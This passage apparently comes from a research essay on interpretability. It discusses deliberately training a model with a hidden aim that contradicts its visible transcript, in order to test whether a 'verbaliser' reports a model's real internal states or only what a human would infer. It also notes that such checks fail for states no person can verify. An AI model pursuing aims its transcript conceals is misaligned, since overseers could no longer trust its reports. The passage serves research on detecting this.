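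Such experiments can also address part of the problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden aim that contradicts what its transcript suggests to a human reader. A verbaliser that only imitated human inference would then report the wrong aim. But researchers can build such cases only for states they know how to create and verify. If a model represented something that no person could check, a verbaliser could pass every control and still report what a person would believe.
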